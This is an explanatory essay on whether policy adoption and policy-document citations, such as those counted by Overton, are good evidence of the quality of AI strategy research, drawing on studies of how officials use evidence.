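# Policy uptake and citation as evidence of the quality of AI strategy research

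## AI strategy research and the ways it is taken up

AI strategy research is work on what governments, AI companies or funders should do about advanced AI, as distinct from technical work on AI systems. Its authors write for people who must decide, for example, whether to restrict chip exports or which tests a company should run before it releases a model. Much of the advice concerns situations that have not arisen yet, so readers can seldom check it against events. Readers and funders tend to look instead at uptake, meaning any visible use of the research by decision-makers, such as citing it, adopting an idea from it or funding more work because of it. Uptake matters to people who want their advice followed, but it is harder to say whether it shows that the advice was good.

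### What the field produces, and for whom

AI strategy research includes surveys of evidence, policy proposals, forecasts and reporting standards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, surveys evidence for policymakers. Its November 2025 update describes how developers now layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage if one fails. The *2025 Year in Review* (2025), the annual letter of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit, includes a proposal for a whistleblower programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces US export controls. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI in London covers a projection of how many AI models will exceed various amounts of training computation through 2028, and STREAM, a standard for how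 AI companies report tests of their models' chemical and biological capabilities.

In a careers guide from about 2022, BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, described a chain that begins with strategy researchers, who work out high-level goals. Policy developers turn those goals into detailed proposals, advocates persuade decision-makers, and other people carry the policy out. The real process is messier, according to the guide, and information also flows backwards. Many organisations do both strategy research and policy development, and the term AI strategy research covers both.

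*AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the main producers, including think tanks such as RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), nonprofits such as GovAI and IAPS, some US government offices, and governance teams inside AI companies. A small group of funders supports this work. GovAI thanks Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and individual donors. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which discloses this when it lists the foundation among the top research organisations. According to BlueDot Impact, Open Philanthropy's own reports on AI forecasting guided its grants. One foundation can therefore fund research, produce it and act on it, so a grant is not necessarily evidence that outsiders value the work.

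### Why feedback from outcomes is rare

AI strategy researchers may wait years and still not know whether their work was useful. Several experts told 80,000 Hours that a lot of AI governance research may prove useless. 80,000 Hours explains in its guide that it is hard to tell which part, because results come late and the usefulness of a given piece is difficult to judge even afterwards.

Some delay is normal. Siar (2023), in *The challenges and approaches of measuring research impact and influence*, cites an estimate that research findings take 17 years on average to reach policy and practice. AI policy can move faster than that, but a policy's effects begin only after it is adopted.

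A second difficulty is that the events this research addresses may happen only once. Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a 2020 essay that any detailed plan for international control of AI, drafted many years in advance, is "almost guaranteed to fail". He compared it to the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945–46, which depended on espionage, technical details and the temperaments of a handful of men. No earlier plan could have settled these things, and the circumstances did not recur, so another plan could not be tried.

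Rare events cause the same problem even when they can recur. Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated that if AI enabled many more science graduates to make a dangerous virus and plan an attack with it, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Suppose AI does give that help, but a critic claims the risk is still 0.15%. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic is about 98.5% on the critic's figure and about 90% on Righetti's, so that outcome is only 1.09 times as probable if the critic is right. It would take roughly 270 years without such an epidemic for the record to favour the critic by ten to one. An actual epidemic caused by a lone attacker would be much stronger evidence for Righetti's figure.

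Two comparisons are also missing, and people often confuse them. Judging whether a policy was good would require seeing the same country without the policy, while judging whether the research mattered would require seeing the same officials without the research. Siar points out that experimental methods, the usual remedy in other fields, are poorly suited to the second problem because it is so hard to construct an acceptable version of the world without the research.

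Forecasts are a partial exception. By the end of 2028, anyone with the data can check GovAI's projection by counting the models above each computation threshold. Another GovAI team asked specialists and forecasters about AI and biological risk, and found that language models had already passed capability levels the experts had not expected until after 2030. Recommendations seldom get such real and quick feedback, which may be partly why BlueDot Impact wrote that how to do AI strategy research well "doesn't seem to have been really figured out yet".

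### Quality, correctness and influence

Because outcomes are so unhelpful, it helps to be precise about what is being judged. One example is a December 2025 GovAI report in which Amelia Michael compared the cost of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates. She found the totals similar and concluded that some other motive, such as subsidies, probably explains why American firms are considering the Emirates.

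*Quality* is how well the work was done given what could be known at the time, including whether its evidence is sound, its reasoning valid and its uncertainty honestly stated. Michael called her estimates provisional, noted that nobody had yet built a data centre of that size in the Emirates, and said that her model leaves out differences in grid connection times. A reader can find these marks of quality on the day of publication.

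*Correctness* is whether the claims are true and the advice would serve its stated aim. If construction later turns out to be far cheaper in the Emirates, the main claim is wrong, but the work may still have been good. A careless analyst can also reach a correct conclusion by luck.

*Influence* is the difference a piece of research made to what decision-makers thought or did. GovAI reports that it discussed the cost of American data centres with US policymakers, but an outsider cannot tell whether the discussions changed any policymaker's mind.

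A *proxy* is something measurable that people use in place of what they want to know. Readers often treat citations as a proxy for influence and influence as a proxy for quality, and either step can fail while the other holds. The expert whom BlueDot Impact quotes on the difficulty of strategy research listed three separate requirements: the work has to be probably right, persuade other people, and go deep enough for somebody to act on it. Uptake bears most directly on whether the work persuaded anyone.

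### The kinds of uptake

The most visible kind of uptake is the policy citation, in which a document by a government, international body or think tank refers to a piece of research. Databases now hold millions of these citations. Adoption goes further than citation, because somebody writes the idea into a law, order, company policy or funding strategy. Governments usually adopt ideas in a public text that outsiders can compare with the original proposal. AI companies adopt ideas in their safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds for their models and the measures that go with those thresholds. GovAI gives companies feedback on these frameworks, and a company that reported its biological tests in the STREAM format would be adopting a piece of GovAI's research. Funding also counts as uptake when a funder pays for more research because of what earlier work showed.

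Evaluators often rank signs of uptake. Siar describes a pyramid that the health research organisation AcademyHealth built for a foundation that wanted to know what its grants had achieved. Page views and downloads are at the base, labelled "awareness". Media mentions and citations in other publications come next, labelled "influence". Citations in policy documents or speeches, briefings for policymakers and requests for expert advice are at the top, labelled "impact". These labels overstate what the indicators measure. A footnote in a ministry's white paper counts as impact even if the cited research did not change what the ministry wrote. Siar warns that the indicators may show only vaguely how research affected the policy process.

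### What decision-makers do with research

A footnote can reflect different uses of research. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of research and government, described seven models of research use in her 1979 paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, which AcaWiki summarizes. Later writers usually reduce these to instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

In instrumental use, which is what most people picture, officials have a problem, research contains an answer, and they act on it. The clearest AI example comes from IAPS, which says that a US bill called Stop Stealing Our Chips incorporated its research on the whistleblower programme. Weiss thought such cases uncommon because they require so many conditions. There must be a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and a choice that depends on information somebody has already identified. The findings must also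 be clear, fit the circumstances, arrive on time, and offend no strong political interest. She accepted that some studies directly affect decisions, but mostly low-level and narrow ones. The whistleblower programme roughly fits that description, since it is a reporting scheme inside a single agency.

Conceptual use is slower, and involves research changing how people see a problem without being tied to a particular decision. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career between research and policy, recommends an earlier Weiss article for the observation that officials use research less to find solutions than "to orient themselves to problems". In AI policy, the standard example is CSET's work on the semiconductor supply chain, which BlueDot Impact credits with "arguably" establishing chip "chokepoints" as a lever for reducing AI risks. An official who now thinks of chips first when AI comes up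 may never have opened a CSET report, and no citation will record that influence. Weiss did not treat conceptual use as a sign of good work, since bad generalisations spread the same way as good ones and newsworthy findings crowd out important ones.

Research is used symbolically when its content does not affect the decision. Landry et al., in *The Ladder of Research Utilization*, describe symbolic use as using knowledge to legitimate views that decision-makers already hold. Weiss had a political version, in which people who have taken a side pick up whatever research supports it, and a tactical version, in which the research matters because it exists, for instance as a reply to critics. A ministry that has decided against an AI bill, for example, might commission a two-year review of AI risk so that the minister has something to say in parliament. Real instances are hard to document because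 organisations leave them out of their annual reports and officials have little reason to admit to them. A close example from outside AI appears in On Think Tanks' *Think tanks and impact* (2025), where Damien King, who runs a Caribbean think tank, recalls a minister who enthusiastically endorsed one of its reports but carried out none of its recommendations in the next seven years.

The categories are rough. Landry et al. repeat Rich's earlier complaint that conceptual and symbolic use are catch-alls. It is also hard to establish which kind of use took place. In *Understanding the use of evidence in policymaking*, Kelly and Pande (2025) found that studies of how to increase evidence use tend to rely on policymakers' self-reports. The distinction is still useful here because the same footnote can result from any of the three kinds of use.

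### What organisations list as achievements

IAPS's 2025 annual letter is a fairly typical example. In it, IAPS reports publishing eight major reports and receiving over 40 media features, as well as an appearance by its chief strategy officer on *The Daily Show*. It lists two bills under "real legislative impact", Stop Stealing Our Chips and the Chip Security Act, which drew on IAPS's work on verifying where chips are. IAPS also says that provisions of America's AI Action Plan, the federal government's AI strategy, reflect its recommendations. The letter ends with a request for donations. IAPS does not review whether any earlier forecast or recommendation was right. Hardly any organisations do this in their annual letters, and donors do not seem to insist on it.

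GovAI gives more room to the substance of its research, with abstracts that state findings and their limits, but its section on policy engagement looks more like IAPS's. GovAI researcher Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) lists the same code in its *Annual Report 2025*, as its director advised the European AI Office on it. Both claims can be true, but every organisation that contributed to a policy can list it as an achievement, so adding up these lists would count the same policy more than once.

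Some evidence of uptake records authorship. Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* gives a single figure for the percentage of an Australian government department's AI guidelines that were "co-written or influenced" by the institute. A government that hires an institute to help write guidance and then publishes it has taken up the institute's work, but has not chosen that work over competing work after it was written.

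ControlAI campaigns against the development of superintelligence and does not present itself as a research institute. Its *2025 Impact report* lists over 200 parliamentarians briefed, a coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers, two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. These are reasonable things for a campaign to count, since its job is to persuade lawmakers. Research organisations count much the same sort of thing, and a reader who saw only the engagement items would have trouble telling which came from researchers.

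Think tanks outside AI have the same habit. On Think Tanks reports that 70% of the think tanks that answered its 2025 survey claimed direct policy influence, so the claim does little to distinguish one from another. At a meeting in South Asia, an officer of the Hewlett Foundation, which funds think tanks, watched researchers easily explain which problem they had worked on and what they had done about it. But when the session turned to measuring impact, they resorted to counting papers, events and tweets.

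Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in the competence, connections and credibility that people gain by doing it, rather than in the written product. CSET's history fits this view well. It began work on export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were paying attention, and by the time they wanted expertise, its researchers were ready to testify to Congress. Its founding director went on to advise the president. If Dafoe is right, a count of citations misses most of the value of the research a funder supports. But that would not make the citations a report does receive evidence that its claims are sound.

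Suppose a foundation officer has no time to read a report and knows only that a government has put the report's main proposal into a rule. She might reason that officials have expert staff and something to lose from bad advice, so a proposal they adopted is probably better than most. Or she might suspect that they took what was at hand when they needed it, from people they already knew. Both happen, so what she concludes about the report should depend on how much more often decision-makers take up good work than bad.

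## Influence and correctness as separate virtues

Research can persuade a government and be wrong, or be right and persuade nobody. Influence and correctness therefore combine in four ways:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Influential | Recommendations behind the Marshall Plan | Structural adjustment policies |
| Not influential | Warnings against the 2003 invasion of Iraq | Mostly forgotten |

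The table uses correctness because enough time has passed to judge how these cases turned out. According to the United Nations University, recommendations by Leo Pasvolsky of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, helped shape the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe. Structural adjustment policies made aid and loans to poor countries conditional on market reforms and spending cuts. In *How can think tanks be agents of social change?*, Enrique Mendizabal (2017), the founder of On Think Tanks, counts promoting them among think tanks' blunders and remarks that "influence is not always a good thing". Some economists would still defend these policies. Less disputed examples are the missile gap, a nonexistent Soviet lead that American analysts warned about, and Reinhart and Rogoff's faulty calculation about public debt.

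On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024) lists warnings that governments ignored. Before the invasion of Iraq, researchers at several think tanks, including the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, questioned the intelligence about Iraqi weapons. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Trade Union Institute and others warned that austerity would slow growth and raise unemployment, but many European governments cut spending.

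Research that was neither right nor influential leaves few traces, since its authors have no reason to mention it. *Even the mighty get it wrong* (On Think Tanks, 2012) contains one, recalling that the judges of *Prospect* magazine's think tank awards found no real winner for foreign policy because no candidate had predicted the European financial crisis or the Arab Spring. A reader who judges research by its uptake sees only the influential reports and has to guess which of them were right.

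### What makes research influential

Timing can decide whether anybody listens to a proposal, even though it doesn't change how sound the proposal is. CIPPEC, an Argentine think tank, aimed its work at several presidential elections, and on its third attempt it presented its recommendations just as Mauricio Macri's future government was looking for ideas and people. Mendizabal writes in *From perception to objectivity*, a book chapter on how think tanks gain credibility, that the same ideas and people would have attracted less interest a year earlier.

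Officials also prefer texts they can read quickly. A literature review by CSSP (2019), a US social policy organisation, found that policymakers want writing without academic jargon and like stories combined with data. Removing jargon usually doesn't make a text less accurate. But a two-page brief has little room for the conditions under which a recommendation would fail, and a report that omits them may well attract more readers than one that includes them.

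Whether research gets used also depends on how well it fits what the reader already wants. Mendizabal cites Andrew Rich's finding that congressional committees called on Brookings more than any other think tank while Democrats controlled Congress, and on the conservative Heritage Foundation once Republicans took over. The relative quality of the two institutions' research can hardly have reversed with the election. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined the scientific papers that congressional documents and US think tanks cite. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in politics united in science* reports that both parties cited only 6.7% of the nearly 200,000 papers. This may be partly because the parties care about different subjects. An experiment with Danish politicians gives stronger evidence that prior views affect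 how research is received. Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* reports that the researchers expected enough evidence to overcome prior attitudes, but found that more evidence strengthened them.

Access to officials helps a report before anyone has read it. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked officials at development bank workshops to choose between hypothetical education programmes. Policymakers would accept an estimated effect on school enrolment about five percentage points smaller to have a programme that a local expert recommended. That difference is roughly the median effect of conditional cash transfers, which pay families on conditions such as keeping children in school. The estimate is imprecise. The preference may be reasonable, since a local expert may know things that a study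 does not cover, but it gives an advantage to researchers whom officials already know.

A similar advantage appears in citations. According to *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025), intergovernmental organisations have directly cited only 0.71% of papers published since 2015, but a paper's chance of being cited exceeds 10% when a co-author already has eight or more papers cited this way. Access does not always bring influence, though. Peru kept its schools closed for two years during the COVID-19 pandemic, longer than any other country, and for most of that time the education ministers were former directors of two leading Peruvian think tanks. On Think Tanks says that education experts still failed to make a convincing case for reopening.

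A paper also has an advantage if it offers a number that officials can repeat. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) showed 1,713 US local officials and government staff pairs of hypothetical programmes, described in tables with randomly varied details, and asked which they would recommend. Respondents recommended programmes with large effects more than 10 percentage points more often when the table gave the effects as percentage changes instead of percentage-point changes or standardised effects. For example, a fall in the eviction rate from 6% to 4.5% can be reported as a fall of 1.5 percentage points or as a fall of 25%, which sounds much larger.

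### The argument from uptake to quality

The foundation officer's first thought, that officials with expert staff tend to adopt better proposals, could still be right. Timing and access can matter a great deal while quality matters as well. But for an adoption to be good evidence that a report is sound, five things need to be true, at least roughly:

1. Adopters can recognise good work.
2. They choose partly on that ground.
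3. What they adopted is what the work said.
4. The work made a difference to the decision.
5. The record of uptake is undistorted.

A government that takes a report's vocabulary and drops its safeguards has not endorsed its argument. If officials used the report only symbolically, they did not select it for its merits. And if funders reward citations, researchers may seek citations they otherwise would not have. So whether a policy follows a report's argument, whether the report influenced it, and whether the citation record is reliable all still need to be tested on actual cases. Experiments have already produced evidence on whether officials recognise good work and act on it.

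### Whether adopters recognise good work

The best evidence that they do comes from Brazil. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues recruited 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, and asked them to guess how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores. They then offered each official the result of one real study, describing only its location and sample size. Officials could get the result by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States.

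They paid the equivalent of about $36 on average, and more for larger studies. They also changed their estimates more after seeing the results of larger studies. Of those who said they preferred large samples, 59% gave statistical precision as a reason. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, found a similar preference for larger studies among US education officials.

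Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a smaller American experiment that points the same way. Researchers showed 232 elected local officials real evidence about policies such as rent control and cash assistance. Evidence from several large studies raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while anecdotes and single small studies barely changed it.

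The best objection comes from a larger experiment, reported in *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?*, which tested 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. They rated correlations, imprecise estimates and convenience samples (people who were easy to reach) as less informative, but most still treated unreliable evidence as informative. When the reported effect was large, poor evidence persuaded them as much as good evidence. The more professionalised politicians did no better than the others.

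Spohn and colleagues suggest that a halo effect explains this. Officials who saw a large effect rated the study behind it as more trustworthy, although its methods were no better. This is nearly the opposite of the ability the argument needs, because it would make exaggerated results look careful. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, also found that policymakers were fairly insensitive to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is. Even Hjort and colleagues calculate that the mayors in their study gave sample size less weight than a model of ideal learning would, and about a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

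These results are easier to reconcile than they look. The Brazilian mayors knew two facts about each study before they decided what to pay, and one was its sample size. Officials seem able to use a sign of quality when they are shown one, at least to some extent. AI strategy reports seldom have a sample size or any other sign that is as easy to check. Their quality depends on whether the scenarios are plausible and the reasoning holds, and specialists disagree about both. Officials probably find good AI strategy research harder to recognise than good trials of childhood programmes, though a ministry with its own technical staff should do better.

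### Whether they choose on that ground

Recognising good research does not help if other factors determine what gets adopted. Hjort and colleagues ran a second experiment on actual policy, with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention. They invited a random group to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality used such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%.

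This is strong evidence that research can change policy, since it involved real decisions by heads of government, but weaker evidence that the quality of the research caused the change. Every mayor at the session heard about good studies, so nobody knows how many would have followed bad ones. The researchers also acknowledge that a recommendation without any evidence behind it might have had a similar effect.

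In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2023), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 randomised trials in which 30 US cities had tested small changes to letters and emails with help from the Behavioural Insights Team. Cities kept the new version in 27% of cases. They kept 25% of the versions that had done worse than the control, 25% of those with a positive but statistically insignificant effect, and 30% of those with a significant positive effect. The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending a similar letter before the trial. Cities that had been doing so kept the new version 67% of the time, compared with 12% for those that hadn't.

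The changes should have been easy to adopt. They were cheap, the cities had tested them on their own residents, and staff had already cleared the political and legal obstacles. Ignorance of the findings does not seem to explain why cities often failed to adopt them, because in 14 of 15 cases staff who remembered their trial's findings recalled them correctly. DellaVigna and colleagues mainly blame organisational inertia, since a city can easily reword a letter that already goes out but needs staff and a routine to keep sending a new one. All 73 trials used a rigorous method, so the study shows that cities often ignore rigorous research, but not whether they prefer it to careless research.

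When Spohn and colleagues varied the evaluation method, officials were only 2.2 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme tested by randomised experiment than one assessed by a focus group, a difference that could be due to chance. Raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2 points. A favourable rather than unfavourable political context added 8.9 points, and a large effect rather than none added 28. Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed took part, and the programmes were imaginary, so the exact figures may not hold for other officials. Still, real political pressure seems unlikely to make officials care more about sample size.

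Quality may matter more over a longer period. Mendizabal's example is the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, which analyses each British budget on the day it is announced and has become known as the umpire of the country's economic debate. He thinks shoddy work would have kept it from earning that reputation, and he is probably right. But he also points out that when the BBC explained why people should trust the institute, it mentioned the lack of party ties, the variety of funders and the calibre of the researchers, but not the quality of the research.

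Reputation also depends on repeated chances to catch mistakes, which budget analysts get every year and AI strategy researchers mostly do not. Without those chances, early success can lead to more success. Mendizabal's chapter lists past impact among the signals that make a think tank look expert, so an organisation that was once lucky with its timing may find it easier to get its next recommendation adopted.

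### How far an adoption should change the estimate

A foundation officer who uses adoption as evidence of quality needs to know how much more often decision-makers adopt good work than poor work. Suppose she believes that 30% of AI strategy reports are good, and that decision-makers adopt 20% of the good ones and 10% of the poor ones. A good report is then twice as likely to be adopted as a poor one, so the likelihood ratio is 2.

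Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Before she hears of the adoption, the odds that the report is good are 3 to 7. Multiplying them by 2 gives 6 to 7, a probability of 6/13, or about 46%, so the report is still slightly more likely to be poor than good.

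Being ignored is very weak evidence that a report is poor, because most good reports are ignored too. Suppose a reader thinks a report has a 30% chance of being good, and that decision-makers ignore 80% of good reports and 90% of poor ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, so learning that the report was ignored lowers the odds that it is good from 3 to 7 to about 2.7 to 7, and the probability from 30% to 28%.

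If decision-makers adopt 60 of 300 good reports and 70 of 700 poor ones, most of the adopted reports are poor, even though a good report is twice as likely to be adopted. The other 240 good reports are not adopted, so a funder who supported only researchers with adopted reports would miss most of the good work.

The assumed ratio of 2 may be too high. In the city trials, a significant positive result raised the adoption rate from 25% to 30%, a ratio of 1.2, which would raise the officer's estimate only from 30% to 34%. Cities adopted 38% of the versions in the top third by effect size and 17% of those in the bottom third, a ratio of about 2.2, but the difference was not statistically significant. They were more than five times as likely to adopt a letter when a similar one already existed. So an adoption in those cities was stronger evidence that a similar letter already existed than that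 the new letter worked.

To be 80% confident that an adopted report is good, the officer would need a likelihood ratio above 9. If decision-makers adopt 20% of good reports, they could adopt only about 2% of poor ones. Some adopters may be that selective, but she would need evidence that this particular one is.

### Rigour and promotion among adopted reports

An average likelihood ratio can hide large differences between adopted reports. Suppose that half of all reports are rigorous, half are heavily promoted through briefings and media work, and the two traits are independent. Suppose also that either trait is enough to get a report adopted. Of 100 reports, 25 are both rigorous and promoted, 25 are only rigorous, 25 are only promoted and 25 are neither. Decision-makers adopt all but the last 25.

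Two-thirds of the adopted reports are rigorous, compared with half of all reports, so the likelihood ratio is again 2. Adoption is therefore reasonable evidence of rigor overall, but that evidence comes entirely from the unpromoted reports. All 25 adopted reports that had no promotion are rigorous, because nothing else could have got them adopted. Only half of the 50 promoted reports are rigorous, the same proportion as before adoption. In this example, the officer can conclude that an adopted report is rigorous if it had no promotion, but she learns nothing about rigor from the adoption of a heavily promoted report.

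Rigour and promotion are unrelated across all 100 reports, but among the adopted ones, the more heavily promoted reports tend to be less rigorous. Statisticians call this pattern Berkson's paradox. Someone who studied only adopted reports might wrongly conclude that promotion makes researchers careless. Heavy promotion is not evidence against a report's rigour here, but it means the officer can no longer treat adoption as evidence for it.

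In practice, many rigorous reports fail without promotion, and lucky timing can get a weak report adopted even if nobody promoted it. Organisations that do careful work may also be better at promoting it, which would make promotion itself a mildly good sign. The officer can ask how likely the report was to succeed even if it had been weak. Guidance that a government commissioned would very likely have been adopted anyway. If a ministry found and used a report by an unknown author without any lobbying, its adoption would be much stronger evidence of its quality, because a weak report would have been less likely to succeed that way.

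### Usefulness to decision-makers

A think tank director might reply that usefulness is part of quality, so uptake measures at least some of what the officer wants to know. A sound report that arrives after the vote, or that no official can understand, has failed at something its authors set out to do. Mendizabal finds this view among policy-driven think tanks, which want relevant, timely and actionable research and count usefulness as part of excellence.

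On Think Tanks argues in *Not influential but useful* that think tanks should be judged by their usefulness instead of their influence. It says that political, economic and social forces affect decisions more than research does, so judging researchers by decisions they could not control is unfair. A think tank that supplied good evidence before a bad decision was still useful to the people debating that decision.

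The director is right that usefulness is a virtue, and some kinds of uptake are decent evidence of it. If officials keep asking the same researchers for briefings, the researchers have probably chosen questions that officials face, explained themselves clearly and delivered on time. A funder could reasonably pay for more of their work for those reasons. But the requests are much weaker evidence that the researchers' claims are sound, because people find think tanks useful for many reasons that have little to do with being right.

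On Think Tanks lists many uses for think tanks. They supply evidence and ideas and train future officials, but they also lend credibility to politicians' proposals and give funders a way to meet powerful people. Politicians out of office can retreat to them, and those in office can blame them when an untested idea fails. One way to sort these uses is by whether the user would stop valuing the research after learning it was wrong. A finance ministry that relied on a revenue forecast would, but a minister who needs somebody to blame for a failed policy would not. An error in the research might even make it easier for the minister to shift the blame.

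Measures of usefulness have the same weakness. Guy Lodge, then at the British think tank IPPR, told On Think Tanks that he took notice if the usual funders declined new projects too often, if the government had not called IPPR in for a week or two, or if the progressive media stopped picking up its work. These are sensible signs for a manager to watch, but they all track demand, so they would reveal an error only if funders, officials or journalists noticed it and cared.

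Judging usefulness separately from quality also has a practical benefit. Officials are more likely to act on clear, timely and actionable advice, so it does more good if it is correct and more harm if it is wrong. A single score combining the two could rate a persuasive mistake above a careful report that few people read. A funder who wants both can ask about each separately.

Some think tank writers treat easy uptake as a reason for suspicion. A January 2025 article from On Think Tanks asks whether people should worry more when officials adopt a think tank's suggestions unexamined than when they reject them. Its author thinks excessive influence may be a sign of weak public institutions or a funder with a stake in the outcome. *Even the mighty get it wrong* had already objected to donors who press think tanks for proof of influence. It argues that it would be dangerous for governments to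 follow everything think tanks say, since even the best ones make mistakes, and that donors should want better-informed policymaking.

The arithmetic supports these writers. If a ministry adopts nine out of ten proposals regardless of quality, the likelihood ratio is 1, and adoption leaves the officer's 30% estimate unchanged. She would learn more from a ministry that rejected most of the proposals it considered and could explain why. To identify one, she would need to see the rejected proposals, which think tanks rarely list in their annual reports.

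## Citation in policy documents and what a count measures

It is much easier to look up which policy documents cite a paper. The usual tool is Overton, a subscription database launched in 2019 that its owners describe as the world's largest index of policy documents. A foundation officer assessing a paper's quality can get a citation count from it in a few minutes, but to interpret that count, she needs to know what Overton counts and what it misses.

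### How Overton finds a citation

Overton's software visits the websites of a curated list of organisations and downloads what they publish, including reports, white papers, clinical guidelines, parliamentary transcripts and legal documents (Szomszor and Adie, *Overton*, 2022). It scans each document for anything that resembles a reference, picks out details such as the title and year, and looks them up in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. If it finds the work, it records the DOI, the permanent identifier that most journals give their articles. It also checks references against the policy documents it already holds, so it can sometimes record a citation of a report that has no DOI.

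Overton defines policy documents as those "written primarily for or by policymakers" and published by an organisation that focuses on policy, such as a think tank. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 17.5 million documents that Overton held in June 2025. Governments had published 86% of them and think tanks 6%, but Overton had found scholarly references in 4.7% of the government documents and 31% of the think tank documents. These figures imply that about a quarter of the documents that cite scholarly work come from think tanks and about half from governments.

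So a policy citation may only mean that someone at one think tank read a paper from another. A think tank can even gain one by citing its own staff, unless whoever does the counting excludes self-citations. The *International AI Safety Report* would also fit Overton's definition of a policy document, since its authors wrote it for policymakers, so every paper in its bibliography could gain a policy citation without any official having opened the paper.

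Overton also misses many citations. According to Murat and colleagues, its matching method favours precision, so it omits some real references to avoid recording false ones. A citation in the database is therefore probably genuine, but the absence of one is weak evidence that nobody cited the work. The method works best on references in Western formats and poorly on Chinese and Japanese documents. Someone who used Overton to compare the uptake of AI research in Washington and Beijing would probably underestimate uptake in Beijing.

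These gaps matter a great deal for AI strategy research, because organisations publish much of it on their own websites, often without a DOI. Overton can catch citations of such a report if it already holds the report as a policy document. But many studies of policy citation count only works with DOIs. Szomszor and Adie, for example, left out about two million references from one policy document to another. Preprints can also cause attention to be missed. In *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023) used a different database, Altmetric.com, and noticed that it sometimes recorded attention to a computer science article under the preprint's DOI, where a search for the published version would not have found it.

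Private advice leaves no document for Overton to download. When GovAI's Markus Anderljung helped draft the EU's Code of Practice, he could have shaped a passage without anybody adding a reference to a GovAI paper. A bill can also contain a think tank's proposal almost word for word and have no footnotes. Murat and colleagues found that documents about law were the least likely to cite scholarly work. Overton could therefore miss some of AI strategy researchers' strongest influence, while counting a passing mention in another think tank's report.

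### How rare policy citations are

Most research gets no policy citations. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, looked up 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them. The cited publications had 2.3 policy citations each on average.

The rate varied by subject and type of publication. Policy documents had cited 12.3% of publications in the social sciences and humanities, about 6% in both biomedicine and the life and earth sciences, and 0.9% in mathematics and computer science. They had cited 4.4% of journal articles but only 0.4% of conference papers. AI governance research appears in all of these fields and formats, so a political scientist's journal article about a proposal may have a much better chance of being cited than an equally good conference paper by a computer scientist about the same proposal.

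Policy citations also take time to accumulate. By June 2020, when Fang and colleagues' data ended, policy documents had cited 6.5% of the publications from 2010 but only 0.8% of those from 2019. Szomszor and Adie found that the works policy documents cite are about ten years old on average, which is older than most AI strategy research. A funder who checks a year after publication will nearly always find no policy citations, whether the paper is good or poor.

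Citation counts from different years are hard to compare because Overton keeps growing. It held 2.7 million documents in June 2020 and 17.5 million five years later, so a paper can gain citations just because Overton has added a ministry's website. Over the same period, the share of documents with a detected scholarly reference fell from 14.5% to 7.7%. Murat and colleagues think this may be partly because Overton has added so many government documents, which seldom cite scholarly work, so the fall doesn't necessarily show a loss of interest in research.

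A few huge documents supply many of the citations. In Szomszor and Adie's data, 0.3% of the files had at least 100 scholarly references each, and these files accounted for 32% of all references. Murat and colleagues found one document with 14,633 references. Its authors are unlikely to have assessed every paper they cited, but each of those citations counts as much as one from a ministry's white paper that cites nothing else.

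### Comparisons with expert judgments

Several researchers have compared policy citations with the results of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment of British universities that affects their funding. Expert panels grade research papers for originality, significance and rigour. They separately grade case studies in which universities describe the effects of their research outside academia. The top grade is four stars.

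Szomszor and Adie took the 6,637 published case studies from the 2014 assessment and looked up the papers each one named as its underlying research. The grades of individual case studies are secret, so they used totals for each university and subject. They tested whether universities with a larger share of four-star case studies also had a larger share of papers near the top of their field for policy citations. The table gives some of their results for papers above the 90th percentile. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two shares rose together in a straight line, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship.

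| Subject | Correlation | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.52 | Yes |
| Education | 0.46 | Yes |
| Computer science | 0.27 | Yes |
| Law | 0.16 | No |
| Politics and international studies | 0.07 | No |
| Public health | −0.20 | No |

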